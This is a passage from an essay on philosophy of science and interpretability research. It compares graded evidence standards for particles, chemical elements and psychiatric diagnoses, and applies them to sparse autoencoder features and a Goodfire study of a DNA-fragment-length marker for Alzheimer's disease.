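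Brigandt makes a similar case for natural kinds and includes practical and political aims. Biologists once divided *Anopheles* mosquitoes into species by whether they could interbreed, which helped to explain how malaria spread. Some now argue for dividing them by ancestry instead, because the finer distinctions are more useful in fighting the disease. The Alabama sturgeon got legal protection as a critically endangered fish after biologists recognised it as a separate species. But conservation doesn't always favour finer divisions, since nobody could protect a vast number of narrowly defined species.

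Khalidi objects that practical interests can distract scientists from real causes. The mosquito case doesn't seem to be a serious problem for him, because the aim of fighting malaria determines which differences matter, not whether the mosquitoes have them. The sturgeon case is harder. If biologists call two slightly different populations separate species partly in order to protect one of them, that aim has helped determine where the boundary falls. Khalidi could reply that the boundary then marks a legal category, while Brigandt would still count the category as a real kind if it served a legitimate purpose well.

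### Doubts about features as such

All of these positions assume that there are units to classify, which is open to question for neural networks. Most work on SAEs relies only on the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions. There is good evidence for this, including the feature that made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, holding that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. If it were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network.

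Sceptics doubt that all knowledge takes this form. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, although nothing in its code stated that aim. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together. We also have a general reason to expect such tacit knowledge. If a system could follow a rule only by looking it up, it would need another rule for applying the first, and so on without end. At some point it must behave correctly without looking up a rule.

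Some components may have no meaning outside the computation they belong to. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated a similar component in a language model might see no pattern and dismiss it as noise. Other components may do one job in one context and a different job elsewhere, so a single label would be misleading.

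Defenders of features can broaden the definition to include circles, such as the one representing the days of the week, or other multidimensional shapes. That is reasonable up to a point, but if any pattern could count as a feature, no experiment could refute the hypothesis. SAEs can still be useful if the strong version of the hypothesis is false, but searching an SAE's dictionary would miss any knowledge that is only tacit in the network.

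### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Experiments can often show whether two classifications compete. If C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the labels from two classifications of the same patients, researchers can test whether each label improves predictions that already use the other. If both do, there is a case for keeping both. If C<sub>1</sub> improves predictions that use C<sub>2</sub>, but not the reverse, then C<sub>2</sub> is redundant for those predictions. Hennig and Brigandt could accept this test as readily as a monist, since which classification best serves a stated aim is an empirical question.

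Evidence also bears on the strong feature hypothesis, though less decisively. Researchers could train small networks on tasks that several known algorithms can solve, including some that use no explicit variable for the rule. If interventions showed that a network followed a rule, but no direction represented it, that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would gain support if the features in dictionaries stopped changing as the dictionaries grew, and accounted for nearly all of a network's behaviour. Failing to find a direction would by itself be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

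Experiments cannot distinguish between two descriptions of a network that predict the same activations and the same result for every intervention. Researchers can still choose the shorter one, but they would need a separate argument that it is truer and not just more convenient.

Other disagreements are partly about what to call a natural kind. According to Brigandt, David Ludwig argues that once people know whether a category is stable, what causes it and which inferences it supports, they learn nothing more by asking whether it is natural. Dupré and a monist could agree on every fact about onions and still disagree about whether the cook's grouping is a natural kind. Genetic data could likewise show how far the Alabama sturgeon differs from its relatives, but not how much weight conservation should have in deciding whether to call it a species.

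## Combining the tests into a graded verdict

A candidate concept usually passes some tests, fails one or two and hasn't been given the rest, so someone has to judge how much confidence these mixed results justify. Particle physicists, chemists and psychiatrists have each written rules for grading their own candidates, and have used them long enough to see how well they work.

### Stars for particles

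The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles what physicists know about particles, grades baryons with stars. Baryons are particles made of three quarks, such as the proton. Many last so briefly that physicists know them only as bumps in graphs of how particles scatter at different energies. A bump might be a new particle, or it might be a fluctuation or a product of the analysis, as a cluster of patients might be.

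On the star scale for particles, four stars mean that a particle certainly exists, three that it very likely exists, two that the evidence is fair and one that it is poor. *N and Δ Resonances* (Burkert, Crede et al., 2019) gives the rules for two large families of baryons. A particle can get three or four stars only if the data include precise measurements of certain types and independent analyses confirm the result. Any other signal gets one or two stars. Physicists who claim a new particle should also show that their model fits well around the bump in the data, not just overall, and that the bump remains when they give some datasets more or less weight.

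Only particles with three or four stars enter the group's *Baryon Summary Table* (2023), and the rest do not count as established. Of the 22 particles in the Δ family in 2019, 12 had three or four stars and 10 had fewer. Particles with fewer stars stay in the full listings, so physicists can keep track of a doubtful candidate without accepting it and can revise what they think it is. For example, before 2012 the group filed all the evidence for one type of heavy baryon under a single two-star entry. It then split the entry in two, and the Particle Data Group's *N(2000) 5/2+* (2026) still gives one of the halves only two stars.

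*Star Ratings of Baryons* (2003) criticised the definitions of the ratings as subjective. The rules have become more explicit since then, but somebody still has to judge whether two analyses are independent, and the group once badly misjudged this.

In 1997 theorists predicted a baryon with five quarks, now called Θ<sup>+</sup>, with a mass of about 1,530 MeV (a unit for the masses of particles). In 2003 an experiment in Japan found a peak at 1,540 MeV. Nine other experiments reported similar peaks within about a year, and nearly all of them seemed too strong to be flukes. The Particle Data Group gave the particle three stars. The group's *Exotic Baryons* (2004) expressed reservations but found it "difficult to deny a place" to something that six experiments claimed to have seen by then.

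Larger experiments found nothing. One team repeated its own experiment with about thirty times as much data, and the peak vanished. The group cut the rating to two stars in 2005 and to one in 2006, and Wohl (2008), in *Pentaquarks*, described the evidence against the particle as overwhelming. (Physicists at CERN have since found other particles with five quarks, but not this one.)

The Θ<sup>+</sup> had seemed to pass two tests, prediction and recurrence. Trilling (2006), in *Pentaquark Update*, explains what was wrong with the recurrence. The peaks were spread over about 30 MeV, far too much for a particle whose mass had to be sharply defined, so the experiments had not really confirmed one another. Several teams had underestimated the background, and some seemed to have selected their data to make the peak look convincing. Trilling also doubts that some of the confirmations would have been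 published if nobody had already announced a discovery. He recommends that a confirmation should meet about the same standard of proof as the original claim.

### Rules for recognising an element

Chemists have an easier task in one respect, because they agree that an element is new if it has a new atomic number. But the heaviest elements exist only as a few atoms, which often decay within seconds. By the 1980s, laboratories in the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany disagreed about who had made several of these elements. The international unions for chemistry and physics, IUPAC and IUPAP, appointed nine scientists from other countries to write the criteria a discovery must satisfy.

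The nine scientists concluded that they could not write such a list. *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element* (Wapstra, 1991) explains that very few properties can prove by themselves that an element is new. One is its X-ray spectrum, which reveals the atomic number. Otherwise, properties must be combined, and which combination is convincing varies from case to case. The group instead asked for an experimental demonstration "beyond reasonable doubt" that atoms with a new atomic number exist, and left the decision to neutral experts.

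It did give those experts some guidance. Confirmation is better done with a different technique in a different laboratory. It should not consist only of repeating the same procedure with the same material, since this could easily repeat an unsuspected error. The experts may waive confirmation only if the data leave no reasonable doubt and repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden.

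The group also separated properties that describe a sample from properties that show which element it is. A half-life usually only describes the sample, because theory can't predict half-lives well enough to match them to elements. Similarly, a list of the most active genes in a cluster of cells describes the cluster but doesn't show that it is a new cell type.

Before settling on its guidance, the group tested it on past claims, including some that had turned out to be wrong. Anyone who proposes rules for AI-found candidates could do the same with phlogiston, argon and the depression biotypes.

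These criteria have worked fairly well. According to Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2020), in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)*, later panels used them to assign the discovery of elements 110 to 118, and the laboratories accepted the decisions. The older disputes were harder, and the names of elements 101 to 109 were not final until 1997. When Hofmann and colleagues revised the criteria, they found that a list was not enough and added guidelines for applying it. Under the draft, a claim was also not to be decided by the number of criteria it meets, according to Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp*.

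### Rules for psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists have nothing like atomic number to tell them when a disorder is new. Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed to establish the validity of a diagnosis in five phases:

1. Describe the patients, including their symptoms, backgrounds and typical triggers.
2. Look for differences in laboratory studies, such as psychological tests and X-rays.
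3. Set rules that exclude people with other disorders.
4. Follow the patients to see whether the diagnosis stays the same and whether they have similar outcomes.
5. Study their families to see whether relatives have the same disorder unusually often.

Robins and Guze applied this method to schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies seemed to separate patients with a poor prognosis from those with a good one. Robins and Guze concluded that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not mild schizophrenia.

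The method was very influential. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* traces a distinction in DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American diagnostic manual, to this result. The manual separated schizophrenia, which had to last at least six months, from a shorter illness called schizophreniform disorder. Robins also led the discussion group that wrote an early set of explicit diagnostic rules, as *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* describes.

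The method has done less well at finding separate diseases. Later editions of the manual estimate that about two thirds of people first diagnosed with schizophreniform disorder go on to have schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, so schizophreniform disorder often seems to be an early stage of the same illness. Follow-up studies can also be circular. If a diagnosis of schizophrenia requires six months of illness, patients who receive it will tend to have worse outcomes partly because the definition excludes people who recovered quickly.

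Family studies have also cast doubt on some boundaries. Relatives of people with schizophrenia are more likely than average to have bipolar disorder, and the two conditions share many genetic risk factors. Robins and Guze gave no rule for cases where outcomes and family history suggest different boundaries. None of their phases tested whether two disorders are separate or merge into each other, and two halves of a continuum could easily differ in symptoms, outcomes and family history.

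As with the depression biotypes, a diagnosis that fails as a separate disease could still help doctors choose treatments.

### Grades of evidence for features

Lamsiyah and colleagues provide something similar for SAE features. They grade the evidence for four types of claim, which can be put roughly as follows:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's description is right | It fits selected examples | It predicts when the feature is active on new examples | It also survives near-misses and counterexamples, and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
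| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good predictions in new settings, with rival methods given equal information and checks for confounding |
| The model uses the feature | It is active alongside others, or an edit without proper controls changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error and for other routes through the network |
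| The feature can steer the model on a task | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Fair comparison with rival methods, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The grades apply to claims, not to features or papers, because there could be weak evidence that a model uses a feature in ordinary operation and stronger evidence that the feature can steer the model. For claims about what a model uses, Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest comparing an edit with other edits of the same size, with edits that should have no effect, and with naturally occurring values.

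The physicists and chemists require confirmation by another team for their highest grade, but the table doesn't. It also has no row for the claim that a feature matches a natural kind. A feature could have the strongest evidence in all four rows and still represent something that isn't a natural kind, such as a toy company's brand.

### How evidence adds up

None of these procedures adds up passes, and a little probability theory shows why. The odds that a candidate is real are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not. When the candidate passes a test, its odds change as follows:

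new odds = old odds × P(pass | real) / P(pass | spurious)

Suppose a real kind passes a test 80% of the time and a spurious one 20%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the concept is a real kind by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or ¼, so one pass and one failure cancel out. Two independent passes multiply the odds by 16. But if two tests share all their errors, the second always gives the same result as the first, so two passes multiply the odds by only 4.

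Most tests are partly independent of one another. Suppose that each test after the first has a 50% chance of repeating the first result and is otherwise independent. After a first pass, a real kind passes each later test 90% of the time and a spurious kind 60%, so each extra pass multiplies the odds that the kind is real by only 1.5. The probabilities below assume that one candidate in a hundred is real before testing.

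| Passes | Independent tests: odds multiplied by | Probability real | Half-repeating tests: odds multiplied by | Probability real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 4 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 | 14% | 6 | 6% |
| 3 | 64 | 39% | 9 | 8% |
| 4 | 256 | 72% | 13.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91% | 20 | 17% |

Five tests that half repeat each other are hardly better than two independent ones. This makes the ten sightings of the Θ<sup>+</sup> much less impressive. Ten independent passes would have multiplied the odds that it existed by about a million, even with modest pass rates of 80% for a real particle and 20% for a spurious one. But the experimenters knew what peak they were looking for and could make similar mistakes in finding it. For much the same reason, a feature that recurs under ten random seeds of the same SAE design has less support than ten independent passes would give it.

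Counting passes would also treat all tests as equally informative. If a real element shows the right X-ray spectrum 80% of the time and a spurious one does so once in a thousand, a pass multiplies the odds by 800, more than four ordinary passes combined. Failures also vary in how informative they are. A small study might detect a real kind only 30% of the time and wrongly pass a spurious one 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by 6, while a failure multiplies them by 0.74, which is very weak evidence against the kind.

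Nobody has measured these percentages for AI-found candidates, and they depend on what "spurious" means. Finding a cluster again in new patients from the same hospital is strong evidence against a fluke, but no evidence against an artefact of the hospital's scanner. Each rival explanation therefore needs its own odds, and reporting a candidate's result on each test is more informative than giving it a single score.

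### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

A candidate from January 2026 shows what such a record looks like. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a study of Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter network that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire, which studies the insides of AI models, wanted to know how the network did it.

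The disease classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The two groups were similar in age and sex. Another 25 people, from the OPTIMA cohort, made up an independent test set. They differed from the 81 mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and their samples may also have gone through different laboratory procedures.

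Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades. It then used gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution from how steeply the output changes as the feature changes. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

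They then tested fragment length without the network. They took seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. To reduce differences between batches of samples, they replaced the raw values with each region's rank within the same person. They ran the selection on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 measurements that were selected in at least 90. A simple statistical model used these 11 to predict who had Alzheimer's. For comparison, they built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

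The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for the 25 people in the test set:

| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
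| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length result is fairly good evidence against a fluke. If about half of the 25 people were patients, a score near 0.78 is almost 20 times as likely when the true score is 0.75 as when the model performs at chance. That is slightly stronger evidence than two independent passes in the example above.

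Goodfire's claim that fragment length carries over to new people better than methylation is less secure. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the gap between 0.78 and 0.55 is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Testing both models on the same people could make the comparison more precise, but Goodfire doesn't report a direct test of the difference.

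The result is even weaker evidence against a confounder that affects both cohorts. For example, blood cells can burst while a sample waits in its tube, adding long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples usually waited longer than other people's, fragment length could predict the diagnosis even if it had nothing to do with the disease. Ranking the regions within each person would remove only some of the effect. Both cohorts come from Oxford (OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing), so they could share some sample-handling practices. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect confounders and that the sample was small and came from a limited population.

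Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier detects something specific to Alzheimer's rather than brain disease in general. They may be right, but a classifier that failed because of a new laboratory's procedures would also score about 0.5. Testing it on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's samples processed together in the same laboratory would distinguish the two explanations.

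The marker has a partial explanation. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with about 147 base pairs on each spool, or 167 including the link to the next. Enzymes tend to cut between the spools, so fragment lengths reflect how the cell had packed its DNA. The 11 measures Goodfire kept were especially likely to involve fragments shorter than 147 base pairs. The researchers suggest that these short fragments come from cells whose control of their DNA has gone wrong, but they haven't shown that Alzheimer's causes this.

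### Grading the candidate

The study bears on three claims: that Pleiades relies on fragment length, that fragment length is a useful marker of Alzheimer's, and that the people it marks form a natural kind. Goodfire doesn't make the third claim.

| Test | Pleiades relies on fragment length | It is a useful marker | The people it marks are a natural kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls against artefact | Not run | Passed against chance; not run against confounders | Not run |
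| Recurrence | Not run | Passed once, in 25 people | Not run |
| Prediction | Passed: a model using only length also worked | Passed for diagnosis | Not run |
| Intervention | Not run | Not run, but a marker doesn't need it | Not run |
| A correct account | Passed: the nine features track length | Passed in part | Not run |
| Unification | Not run | Not run, but a marker doesn't need it | Not run |

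No claim has failed a test, mostly because Goodfire ran so few. For the claim about the network, the obvious next step is to ablate the nine features. Gradient attribution only estimates the effect of doing so, and Lamsiyah and colleagues require a targeted edit in their table before they count the evidence as moderate. Training a second SAE with a new seed, and another on a version of Pleiades with random parameters, would also be cheap compared with collecting more blood.

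The evidence for the marker is better. It would probably count as moderate in the same table, because the model made good predictions for new people and beat two relevant baselines. By the physicists' standards, it could get at most two stars until an independent team confirmed it. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way.

Fragment length would be a weak test by itself even if its score of 0.78 were confirmed. If the results for patients and for other people follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would catch about 71% of patients and wrongly flag about 29% of everyone else. In a group where one person in ten has Alzheimer's, only about a fifth of those flagged would have the disease. Doctors can already use blood tests for a protein called p-tau217, which have scored above 0.9 in several large studies. Those studies mostly tested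 whether people had the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's. Fragment length could still be useful if it improved predictions that already use p-tau217.

The claim about a natural kind has hardly any evidence for or against it. Doctors supplied the category "Alzheimer's", and the classifier learned to recover it, so the study could not have discovered a new group of patients. Fragment length is also continuous, and need not divide people into separate groups. Similarly, fever is a useful marker of infection, but people with a fever don't all have the same disease.

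Somebody could still use this marker to propose a kind, such as a form of Alzheimer's in which certain cells lose control of their DNA and release short fragments. Researchers would have to look for a separate group among people diagnosed with Alzheimer's and check whether its members also decline at a similar rate or respond to the same drugs. They would also need to find the cells that release the fragments and show that correcting the fault in those cells changes the course of the disease.
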